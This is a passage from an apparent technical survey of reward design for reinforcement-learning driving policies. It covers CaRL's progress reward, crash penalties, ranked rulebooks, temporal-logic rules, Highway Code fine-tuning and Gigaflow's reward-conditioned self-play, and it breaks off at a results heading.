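RC is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step. The five p factors are soft penalties, which reduce the reward for progress without ending the drive.

| Condition | Factor in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre (outside junctions) | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Above the speed limit | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over |
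| On course for a collision within one second | 0.5, for the next 500 steps |
| Harsh acceleration, jerk or turning | 1 minus a twelfth for each of six limits broken, for the next 500 steps |

A serious violation ends the drive, so the car earns no reward from the rest of the route. The serious violations are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is a further penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and 0 for the other violations.

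On a one-kilometre route, each metre is worth 0.1 points. If a car covers one metre in a step while 35 centimetres from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane and 2 km/h over the limit, it earns 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.06 points.

This reward closes the green-light loophole because a stationary car earns nothing, whatever the colour of the light, and no drive can earn more than 100 points. It also gives sensible results in the earlier example. Going round the parked van earns nothing for those 20 metres but lets the car earn points on the rest of the route. Going round the queue also loses the reward for 20 metres, and the car still has to stop at the red light.

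But the reward still doesn't account for why traffic has stopped. Suppose a 100-metre queue at roadworks will move off in a minute, and the oncoming lane is clear. A car that overtakes the queue at 10 metres per second goes ten seconds without reward and then earns 0.1 points per step. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, overtaking is worth about 3.7 points and waiting about 0.02, so the reward strongly favours overtaking.

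Jaeger and colleagues say that their reward specifies what to do but not how to do it. The lane-centre factor is an exception. They report that without it, the policy still learned to drive but ignored the lanes. Like earlier designers, they had to write part of the lane rule as a required behaviour.

### The effect of batch size

PPO updates the network repeatedly, each time averaging over a group of recorded steps called a mini-batch. Larger mini-batches let developers collect data from many simulators at once, which makes long training practical. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with the two rewards and two mini-batch sizes, and measured the policies' driving scores in CARLA.

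| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, followed by the spread between them. With the Roach reward and large mini-batches, the policy stayed still on many routes. A stationary car in the right position loses no points for its position or heading, but a policy early in training may lose points for both if it starts driving. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more steps makes training smoother and therefore more likely to settle in a local optimum.

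Training in this comparison stayed at 10 million steps, so larger mini-batches also meant about a quarter as many network updates. By the end, the policy trained with the Roach reward had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so it might have improved with more training. CaRL's reward did better with the same reduction in updates, which counts in its favour. But when each reward is used with the mini-batch size that suits it, the gap is only 4 points, less than the spread between runs with the Roach reward.

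Scaling up training produced the larger gain. Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch size to 16,384 and trained for 300 million steps, which took a week on eight GPUs. They tested the policy on 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
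| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning in a learned simulator | 7 | 39% |

A version of CaRL trained on 10 million steps scored 31, so the extra training and larger mini-batches roughly doubled the score. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Roach trained for 10 million steps with its original settings and saw only 30 metres ahead, compared with CaRL's 78. Jaeger and colleagues did not train a policy with the Roach reward for 300 million steps, which would have been the most direct test of the reward's effect.

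PDM-Lite leads, but it gets advance notice from the benchmark of which dangerous situation is coming, and it has special rules for some of these situations. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4. Most of CaRL's violations came from missing motorway exits and from being hit by cars running red lights.

### Does CaRL's reward prefer a crash to staying parked?

Completing the route earns 100 points and a collision subtracts 1. The appendix to *CaRL* confirms this scale by defining progress as a percentage and describing the sum of the rewards as ranging from 0 to 100. Without discounting, a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. The reward therefore fails the crash-or-park test. A car that crashed after 1% of every route would score the same as a parked one, which on one-kilometre routes means a crash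 every ten metres.

Jaeger and colleagues succeeded in designing a reward under which the best possible drive also gets the best possible driving score. But the reward may still rank worse drives in the wrong order. The driving score they used has the same fault, because it gives 30 to a car that hits another vehicle halfway along the route and stops there, but 0 to a car that never moves.

They keep the crash penalty T small because a large one can teach an untrained car to stay parked. An untrained car that crashes after 5% of its route earns 4 points with a penalty of 1, but would earn −15 with a penalty of 20.

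They also rely on ending the drive as a punishment, since a car that crashes halfway loses the 50 points it could have earned on the rest of the route. But this loss shrinks as the car nears its destination, and discounting reduces it further. At 10 metres per second on a one-kilometre route, the rest of the route is worth at most about 10 discounted points at any time.

Suppose such a car is waiting to pull out at a junction. If it goes now with a probability p of an immediate crash, its expected return is 10(1 − p) − p = 10 − 11p. If it waits five seconds for a safe gap, its return is about 6. Pulling out therefore scores higher whenever the chance of a crash is below about 36%. With a collision penalty of 100, that threshold would be about 3.6%.

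The reward encourages more caution than this suggests because it penalizes near misses. If the car comes within a second of a collision, its reward halves for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. The car in the example then loses about 5 points, five times the explicit penalty for a crash, so waiting scores higher if pulling out would cause a near miss.

The small penalty makes sense early in training, but less so as the policy improves. Jaeger and colleagues could have raised T during training, as Knox and colleagues recommend, but they describe only one value. CaRL hit other vehicles far less often than Roach did, but twice as often as PDM-Lite. Some of the difference between CaRL and PDM-Lite may come from PDM-Lite's lower speed and extra information.

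The version for nuPlan comes closer to passing the test. Its scenes last 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early would lose no reward by crashing in the time left. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies drove aggressively in this setup, so they gave 60 of the 100 points for surviving to the end of the scene and 40 for progress. A parked car now earns 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene earns about 50. But driving still scores higher on average than parking unless almost four in five drives end in such a crash.

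### Dense and simple rewards

Roach uses a dense reward, which gives detailed feedback at nearly every step on how the car should be driving. At the other extreme, a sparse reward comes only at the end of a drive. CaRL's reward is between the two, because it rewards progress at every step but gives little guidance on how to achieve it.

Researchers disagree about whether simple or complex rewards are more likely to trap a policy in a local optimum. Delavari and colleagues list oversimplified rewards as a cause, whereas Jaeger and colleagues blame rewards with many competing terms. The mini-batch experiment supports both views to some extent. The simple reward did worse with small mini-batches, which is consistent with earlier findings that such rewards give too little guidance in traffic, and the dense reward failed with large mini-batches.

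In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept Roach's reward but changed what the policy outputs. The policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways position, which a formula turns into a smooth path, instead of controlling the steering and pedals directly. On an older CARLA benchmark with 76 routes, their policy scored 80, the original Roach 75 and the released version of CaRL 58. They caution that the comparison with CaRL isn't fully fair, because CaRL had trained with a different car and a different version of the simulator. The comparison with Roach is more informative and shows that a policy can improve while its flawed reward stays the same.

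Results in nuPlan also complicate the case for simple rewards. CaRL scored 93.1, ahead of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, using a reward with added terms for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, weighted to match nuPlan's own score. A version trained on the simpler reward scored 90.6, although it also had half as much training. Jaeger and colleagues generally advise against the added terms, because in CARLA a policy can collect most of them by standing still. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't avoid driving.

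*Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) uses both a dense and a sparse reward. A teacher policy learns from a dense reward with penalties for lane position, heading, lane crossings and collisions, and its knowledge then helps a student policy that has a sparse reward. For lane following, the student gets 1 point if it ends within two metres of its goal without a collision, and 0 otherwise. This avoids rewarding the student for waiting or staying centred, but it also leaves out the lane rule, so a car that drives the whole way in the wrong lane scores 1 if it doesn't hit anything. The sparse reward also gives the same score, 0, to a crash and a safe stop halfway.

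## Can ranked traffic rules serve as the objective?

Almost everyone agrees that avoiding a crash matters more than arriving, but a reward that gives a crash and a safe stop the same score omits this priority. A designer can state it directly by ranking the rules instead of weighting them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) call a set of prioritized rules a rulebook. They developed the idea at the driverless-car company nuTonomy to specify how its cars should behave.

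In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score. The score is zero if the car obeys the rule and rises with the seriousness of the breach. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else in the scene. Censi and colleagues don't exclude any outcome, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to choose one.

The designer has to decide how to measure a breach. Censi and colleagues give three ways to score breaches of a 45 km/h speed limit: 1 for any breach, the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by how far the top speed exceeded the limit. The table applies each score to three drives that stay within the limit apart from the speeding shown.

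| Drive | Any breach | Seconds over | Seconds × km/h over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 km/h for 10 seconds | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 km/h for 4 seconds | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 90 km/h for 2 seconds | 1 | 2 | 90 |

Under the first version, a car that has briefly exceeded the limit has no reason to slow down again. The burst at 90 km/h is the best of the three drives under the second version and the worst under the third. Censi and colleagues favour graded scores because a car may have to break a rule to obey a more important one, and should then break it as little as possible. For an unavoidable collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that the car still brakes as hard as it can.

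### Comparing two drives

A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked, which makes it a partial order. (Censi and colleagues use the slightly broader term "preorder", because two rules may also share a rank.) Drive x is at least as good as drive y if x makes up for every rule it breaks more seriously than y by doing better on a higher-priority rule. In symbols, where r(x) is the violation score of x under rule r:

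for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

If the rules form a single list, comparing two drives works like alphabetizing two words. The drive that does better on the top rule ranks higher, and the next rule matters only if they tie on the first.

Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths.

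| Rule | a: stops behind it | b: squeezes past in lane | c: crosses the lane line | d: crosses it on a longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance from the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

Avoiding blockage has the highest priority and minimizing path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance come in between, with no priority between them. Path a is worse than the other three because only it leaves the car blocked. Path c is better than d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal.

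The other two pairs, b with c and b with d, stay unranked. Path b breaks the clearance rule and c breaks the lane rule, and neither rule outranks the other. Path b's shorter length doesn't decide the order, because path length ranks below both rules.

Adding a priority between lane keeping and clearance settles both pairs. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks higher, it is c, d, b, a. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, the planner stayed in its lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the line when clearance did.

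The gaps are deliberate, so that a regulator could fix a few priorities and leave the rest to each region or manufacturer. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every preference already settled: adding a priority between two rules, adding a new rule below all the others, and merging rules of equal rank into one score. The merged score can be a weighted sum, so rulebooks can still use weights, but only among rules of equal rank.

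### From a ranking to a reward

Most training methods need a single number to optimize. For example, a policy might have three pass-or-fail rules, which in order of priority are to avoid collisions, stay in the lane and reach the destination. If the rules are given weights of 4, 2 and 1, adding the weights of the rules it passes puts the eight possible results in the right order.

| Rank | No collision (4) | In lane (2) | Arrives (1) | Total |
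|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 6 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 4 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 0 |

This works because each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined. A parked car scores 6 and a car that crashes scores at most 3, so the reward passes the crash-or-park test that most of the published rewards failed.

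However, the ranking doesn't solve the problem of the parked van and the queue at a red light. Waiting behind the van for ever scores 6 and going round it scores 5, so the car waits. If the designer ranks arriving above lane keeping, the car goes round the van but may also overtake the queue. As with a penalty, the order produces the right behaviour in both cases only if some rule distinguishes them. For example, a blockage rule could ignore vehicles that are waiting at a light.

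Fixed weights also fail to reproduce the ranking if violation scores have no upper limit. Suppose the higher rule counts seconds spent over the centre line, with a weight of 100, and the lower one counts seconds of delay, with a weight of 1. One second over the line then outweighs 99 seconds of delay but not 101, whereas the ranking always favours waiting. Raising the weight to 1,000 only raises that threshold to 1,000 seconds. Capping the delay score at 100 doesn't help either, because with the original weight, half a second over the line adds only 50 points, less than a 60-second delay.

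One argument against strict rankings is that they can make a car wait an hour to avoid touching a line on the road for half a second, which few passengers would want. A designer can prevent this by counting very small breaches as compliance, but has to choose the threshold.

### A reward that preserves the ranking

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, get round the problem by scoring whether the car obeys a rule separately from how well it obeys it. Each rule gets a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the car obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. A larger value means that the car obeys by a wider margin. With N rules, numbered from the most important, the reward is

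R = sum over all rules i of [a^(N−i+1) × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N]

The step function is 1 if ρ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The constant a must be greater than 2, and every ρ must lie between −a/2 and a/2. Veer and colleagues use a = 2.01.

With three rules, the bonuses for obeying them are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so a drive that obeys only the first rule earns 2.07 more in bonuses than one that obeys only the other two. The rest of the reward is the average of the robustness values, which can differ by at most 2.01 between two drives, so it can't reverse the order. The same proof works for N rules, because obeying rule k earns a^(N−k+1), obeying every lower-ranked rule earns less than a^(N−k+1) − a in total, and the averages differ by at most a.

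The formula preserves the rule ranking only when drives differ in which rules they pass or fail. When drives obey the same rules, their rewards differ only by their average robustness, which weights every rule equally. Suppose two drives both involve a collision but stay in their lanes and arrive. The first has robustness values of −0.2 for collision, 0.5 for lane keeping and 0.1 for arrival. The second, with a harder collision, has −0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their averages are 0.13 and 0.20, so the drive with the harder collision earns the higher reward. Under a rulebook with graded scores, the drive with the gentler collision would rank higher.

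The bonuses also double with each added rule. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules at nuTonomy, which would make the top bonus about 35,000. They estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules. The top bonus would then have 61 digits, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round away the bonuses for the lowest-priority rules. They propose sorting the 200 rules into about a dozen priority groups. With one pass-or-fail test per group, the top bonus would be about 4,300.

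Veer and colleagues used their reward to choose paths rather than to train a policy. Their planner compares 7,776 sequences of steering and acceleration, picks the one with the highest reward and then refines it in small steps. This refinement uses a smooth curve instead of the step function, so the ranking of the rules holds only approximately when a rule is close to its limit. Computing each new plan took about a tenth of a second.

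In simulation, the planner's car approached a stationary vehicle from behind. When it was going too fast to stop in time, it moved into the next lane, or onto the shoulder if another car blocked that lane. When it could stop in time, it stopped in its lane, because both lane-line rules ranked above the minimum-speed rule.

### Rules about time

Many traffic rules, such as stopping before driving on, concern the order or duration of events. Temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, combines statements about a single moment with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "always in lane" is true of a drive if the car is in its lane at every step.

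Signal temporal logic, the version that Veer and colleagues use, adds measured quantities and time limits, and it also supplies the robustness values. For "always below 45 km/h", the usual robustness is the smallest margin over the drive, so a drive that peaks at 50 km/h gets −5. "Eventually" takes the largest value instead of the smallest. A stop-sign rule can combine "eventually" and "always" by requiring that, at some point, the car stays stationary in the stopping zone for one second.

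In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) point out that such scores reflect only the worst case. A car that travels at 50 km/h for a minute gets the same −5 as one that reaches 50 for a moment. Their system also lets the designer add up a violation over time and over all the pedestrians or vehicles involved.

The system first looks for a way to drive that satisfies every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the rules in order of priority and keeps the violations as small as possible. It does this without a combined reward. The approach suits a planner that works out each manoeuvre from a model of the car, but a policy in training usually needs a reward.

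### Ranking drives and ranking policies

The break-even problem that Knox and colleagues found in crash penalties remains even when individual drives are ranked correctly. With the weights 4, 2 and 1, a parked car always scores 6, a successful drive scores 7, and a crash that breaks all three rules scores 0. A policy that drives therefore outscores a parked car on average as long as it crashes on fewer than one drive in seven.

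If a designer instead ranks policies strictly, starting with the probability of a collision, the parked car will always rank first, because driving always carries some risk. The ranking doesn't supply an acceptable level of risk below which progress begins to matter, so the designer has to set one separately.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to ranked objectives without first merging them into one number. The training scenes are junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. Safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road) ranks first, followed by risk (keeping clear of others), lane keeping, progress and comfort. Risk comes directly below safety so that the policy is penalized for near misses before it can gain from progress. Because lane keeping ranks above progress, a car that followed this order strictly would also stay behind a parked van rather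 than leave its lane to pass.

### Two early training experiments

Researchers had already trained policies with traffic rules, but without strictly ranking them. In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a single policy shared by 40 simulated cars on a small road network with no traffic lights. At each step, a car's reward was its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for each rule it broke. The three rules were to slow down at junctions, keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and use the right-hand lane when it was free.

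The speed reward can't exceed 1, so a car never gains by breaking a rule within a single step. A car that crosses a junction at the maximum speed of 50 receives 1 − 1 = 0, while one that slows to the permitted 10 receives 0.2.

Cars trained with the rules had fewer collisions and drove more slowly and at more similar speeds than cars trained without them. As the number of cars increased from 10 to 80, collisions kept rising among the cars trained without rules. The cars trained with rules had far fewer collisions, but in heavy traffic they formed jams, and adding more cars no longer increased the total distance driven.

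The reward had no penalty for collisions, so this doesn't show that rules work better than a well-designed collision penalty. A crashed car stopped for a while and earned nothing. In one version of the experiment, it rejoined the traffic after about ten steps, so it lost at most about 10 points, less than it would lose by breaking one rule for eleven steps. Talamini and colleagues note that a driver could break a rule to avoid a collision, but these weights don't always make that worthwhile.

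Bogdoll and colleagues based their reward for blocked lanes on a rulebook with two levels. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane and staying on the road, so only the penalties for leaving the lane or the road shrink near an obstacle. Each rule is written in temporal logic as a condition that must always hold. The policy trained on ordinary driving for 3,000 steps before it encountered blocked lanes.

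The reward is still a weighted sum, so the priorities are not strict. The lane penalty grows with the distance driven outside the lane, and over a long enough distance it could in principle equal the penalty for a collision. In the master's thesis behind this work, *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Qin (2023) also notes that the reward's coefficients needed tuning by hand and that it was unclear whether the method would scale to more rules or work at higher speeds.

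### Training on the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. They trained a network that takes a camera image, measurements of the car's motion and a route instruction, and outputs throttle, steering and a written explanation. The network first learned by imitation from about 20,000 images recorded while a rule-based program drove in CARLA. They then refined it with reinforcement learning, using three rules from the UK Highway Code.

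| Rule | What the check requires |
|---|---|
| Safe speed (Rule 125) | A speed no higher than the lowest of four thresholds, for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility |
| Following distance (Rule 126) | A gap of at least the normal stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road condition and vehicle |
| Road-user priority (Rule H) | Starting to slow down for pedestrians or cyclists at certain junctions and crossings |

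These formulas are the researchers' interpretation of the Code. For example, if a wet road doubled the required gap and poor visibility multiplied it by 1.5, a car on a wet road in fog would have to leave twice the normal gap, not three times.

A second network, which doesn't change during training, turns each image into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road is wet or someone is crossing. A logic program uses these facts to work out which rules apply and how strict they are. For each image, the policy proposes four actions. A simple model of the car's motion predicts the result of each action, and the program checks it against the rules. The reward is

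R = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules obeyed − squared difference from the expert's action

An action scores 1 for each rule it obeys and −1 for each rule it breaks, and rules that don't apply are left out. Suppose all three rules apply and the action obeys two. The rule part of the reward is 0.33 + 0.03, or about 0.37. If the throttle differs from the expert's by 0.3 and the steering by 0.1, the reward drops by 0.10 to 0.27. Training then raises the probability of actions that scored above average for their image.

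The three rules have equal weight, so failing to slow for a pedestrian carries the same penalty as driving slightly too fast. The penalty also depends on how many rules apply. For failing to slow, it is 2.05 points when no other rule applies and 0.68 when all three do.

Dagda and colleagues compared three variants of the training method on about 3,600 new images. The variants passed between 97.3% and 97.6% of the rule checks, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. The table shows the best variant. The rule scores range from −1 to 1 and include only images in which the rule applied.

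| Measure | Imitation only | With rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe-speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority score | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 19.2% |
| Average steering error | 18.7% | 5.4% |

Before rule training, the policy passed 92.9% of all checks but failed the road-user check every time that check applied, so the overall pass rate is a poor summary of its behavior. Rule training eliminated the road-user failures but improved following distance only slightly. Dagda and colleagues suggest that following distance is harder to improve because it also depends on what the vehicle ahead does.

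They then removed each rule from the reward in turn and retrained the policy.

| Rules in the reward | Road-user violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without road-user priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. The following-distance results support this, since those violations rose clearly only when the following-distance rule was missing. But removing the speed rule barely affected speeding and raised violations of road-user priority almost as much as removing the road-user rule itself.

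A possible explanation is that all three rules reward slowing down, and the road-user check only requires the car to start slowing. The best variant braked in 38.7% of cases when driving straight, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated less often. A policy that brakes more in general will pass more road-user checks, whether or not it has learned to respond to pedestrians.

The 6.1% can't be compared directly with the total failure before rule training. The following-distance score of 0.80 implies a failure in about 10% of the images where that rule applied, but the removal test gives 5.9%, probably because it also counts images where the rule didn't apply.

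The same logic program supplied the reward and graded the finished policy, so the 97.6% measures agreement with that program. If the second network misses a pedestrian, the road-user rule doesn't apply, and the policy isn't penalised in training or in the test. The pass rate for safe speed on ice rose from 43.6% to 100%, but the paper describes recording only in clear and rainy weather, so the network may have mistaken wet roads for icy ones. The smaller throttle and steering errors aren't independent evidence either, because the reward also penalised differences from the expert. CARLA's exact information about each scene could be used for a more independent test.

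The test was also offline and open-loop. The policy predicted actions for the next five time steps from recorded data and never drove the car. Dagda and colleagues plan closed-loop tests in CARLA. None of the rules requires the car to make progress, and only the penalty for differing from the expert discourages constant braking.

### Who sets the priorities?

Censi and colleagues give an example in which the order of two rules decides which vehicle the car hits. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and needs 12.9 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding those caused by others, it stays in its lane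 and hits the vehicle there, which is driving on the wrong side.

The second order protects the company from blame but leads to a higher-speed collision. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices. They want national or global regulations to settle the main priorities for safety and liability after public debate, and they regard almost everything below human safety as open for discussion. A rulebook makes this debate easier than a list of weights, because people can argue about whether clearance matters more than lane keeping without knowing how either is scored.

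A single ranking of rules may not suit every situation. At a busy junction, hesitation can confuse other drivers, which may justify a different order. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and lets users change the priority of a whole group. Users therefore do not have to reorder every pair of rules, but someone still has to define when each order applies.

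### Rules that need judgement

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code and turned those relevant to driverless cars into a program. The program takes a car's beliefs about the scene and its intentions as input and returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it.

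Some rules are hard to encode this way. The Code requires drivers to be considerate, and Collenette and colleagues pass this requirement to the car without defining it. Following the Code to the letter can also look strange to others. For example, the Code allows drivers to switch off their headlights at night on lit roads. The program also leaves out the Code's order of priority, in which police officers override temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and permanent signs override everyday rules.

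Collenette and colleagues compared two simple simulated drivers, one that followed both the "must" and "should" rules and one that followed only the "must" rules. Both stopped at red lights, but the second driver turned right in front of oncoming traffic and stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car. The researchers suggest that the "should" rules can partly stand in for vague duties such as consideration, because these rules describe many everyday forms of it.

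### When the facts are wrong

A rule is only as reliable as the facts it depends on. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, a rule about giving way to pedestrians won't protect that person, however well it is written. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner has access to other road users' future movements, and Collenette and colleagues assume that the car's beliefs are correct. Dagda and colleagues rely on a network to extract the facts from images.

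Explicit rules at least make such errors easier to trace. Collenette and colleagues' program receives the car's beliefs as a list, so an investigator can find out whether the car ignored a rule or applied it to a false belief. This depends on the car reporting its beliefs accurately. The researchers mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests.

### Checking rules outside the policy

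Developers can also apply rules after training, as a separate check on what a learned policy proposes. In the driverless trucks described in PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the learned planner proposes several trajectories, and a safety layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one. PlusAI gives no figures for how often Guardrails rejects a trajectory or misses a bad one.

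A separate check avoids the problem of averages because it applies to each plan, so a good record elsewhere can't make up for a violation. When a law changes, developers can update the check without retraining the policy. But the check can only choose among the plans it receives, so the truck needs a fallback in case all of them fail. If the check and the planner use the same sensor data, both will miss a pedestrian who doesn't appear in it.

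Xiao and colleagues propose checking a car's trajectory after the drive. The check rejects the trajectory if their method can find another from the same starting point that violates the rules less, given the rules' priorities. A car that leaves its lane to avoid a pedestrian therefore passes if every alternative would have been worse, although a simple count of violations would penalize it. Because the check is made in hindsight, it may reject a choice that was reasonable given what the car could observe at the time.

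## Can one policy be trained for many different objectives?

Designers usually choose a ranking of rules or a set of weights before training. If a company or regulator later wants a more cautious car, developers have to change the reward and train again. Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones this choice by recording the outcomes of a drive as separate numbers and combining them only after someone has chosen the weights.

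In this approach the reward for a step is a list of numbers, r₁ to r_N, with one number for each outcome. The performance of a policy is a list too, J₁ to J_N. For any weights λ₁ to λ_N, the overall performance is

J = λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂ + … + λ_NJ_N

Once a tester has measured the separate values, trying new weights takes only arithmetic. In the parked van example, the two outcomes are the time to reach clear road and the chance of a collision. Each second subtracts 1 point, and the last three columns show the expected return for three collision penalties.

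| Option | Time | Chance of collision | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 | Penalty 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then pass | 12 s | none | −12 | −12 | **−12** |
| Pass slowly | 6 s | 1 in 1,000 | −6.1 | **−7** | −16 |
| Pass fast | 3 s | 1 in 100 | **−4** | −13 | −103 |

The fast pass is best for penalties up to 333, the slow pass from there to 6,000, and waiting above that.

A weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose the car could also pause briefly, which takes ten seconds in total and leaves a collision chance of 1 in 2,000. This is quicker than waiting and safer than the slow pass, but no collision penalty makes it score best. At a penalty of 6,000, waiting and the slow pass both score −12 and the brief pause scores −13. Passing at once scores best at lower penalties, and waiting scores best at higher ones.

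### Showing the weights to the policy

A developer could train a separate policy for each set of weights, but three values for each of ten weights would require 59,049 policies. Reward conditioning requires only one policy. During training, the weights change at random from drive to drive, and the policy receives them as extra inputs. Without these inputs, the policy could not distinguish drives that have identical observations but call for different actions, so it could learn only what works best on average.

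After training, a developer sets the policy's inputs to the desired objective weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) applies this method to a mobile robot, whose style can then change gradually as the weights shift from one set to another, without retraining.

### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) used reward conditioning on a very large scale. Its simulator, Gigaflow, was built at Apple and trains by self-play, with copies of one policy controlling all the road users. Each simulated world holds up to 150 road users, ranging in size from a pedestrian to a large van, and 38,400 worlds run at once. The policy trains with PPO and uses no recordings of human driving.

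Every road user draws its own reward weights at the start of a drive. The table gives the main terms.

| Event | Reward | Random range |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | Must come within 2 to 12 metres |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | Weight from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
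| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −weight for each of three limits broken | 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller terms cover lane position, direction of travel, reversing, speed and time. The preferred position within the lane also varies, so some drivers keep left of the centre and others keep right.

Each driver observes its own weights but not those of other drivers. Some surrounding drivers are cautious, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic, so the policy can't count on an oncoming car to give way. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally unable to see other vehicles and had up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

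Changing the red-light weight alone can change whether a driver runs a red light. Suppose a driver will earn 1 point just beyond a light that stays red for another ten seconds. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, waiting lowers the value of that point by about 0.03. If the junction is clear, the driver does better to wait only if its red-light weight is above 0.03. For a light that stays red for a minute, the threshold rises to 0.18.

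Saleem and Kim's reward gave their car a similar incentive to run red lights. Gigaflow's designers reduced the problem by limiting every red light to ten seconds, and they report that the trained policy also waits at longer lights in other simulators.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on eight GPUs. Most of that driving is uneventful and the critic predicts it well, so the advantages are close to zero and barely change the policy. Gigaflow discards the roughly 80% of steps with the smallest advantages, which more than doubles training speed. Some skills still appear late. In one test, closed roads forced three streams of traffic to merge without lights, and the policy succeeded reliably only near the end of the run.

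By Knox and colleagues' standards, this reward penalises collisions far too lightly. Even with the highest collision weight, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts only 4 points. If we count only collisions and one destination per drive, a car that arrives on four drives and has such a crash on the fifth scores the same as a parked car.

The trained policy nevertheless crashed very rarely in its own simulator. With 50 cars in each world, all given cautious weights, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States. The comparison favours the policy, because every other car in the simulator was driven by the same cautious policy and the simulator leaves out errors that real sensors make.

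### Results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax

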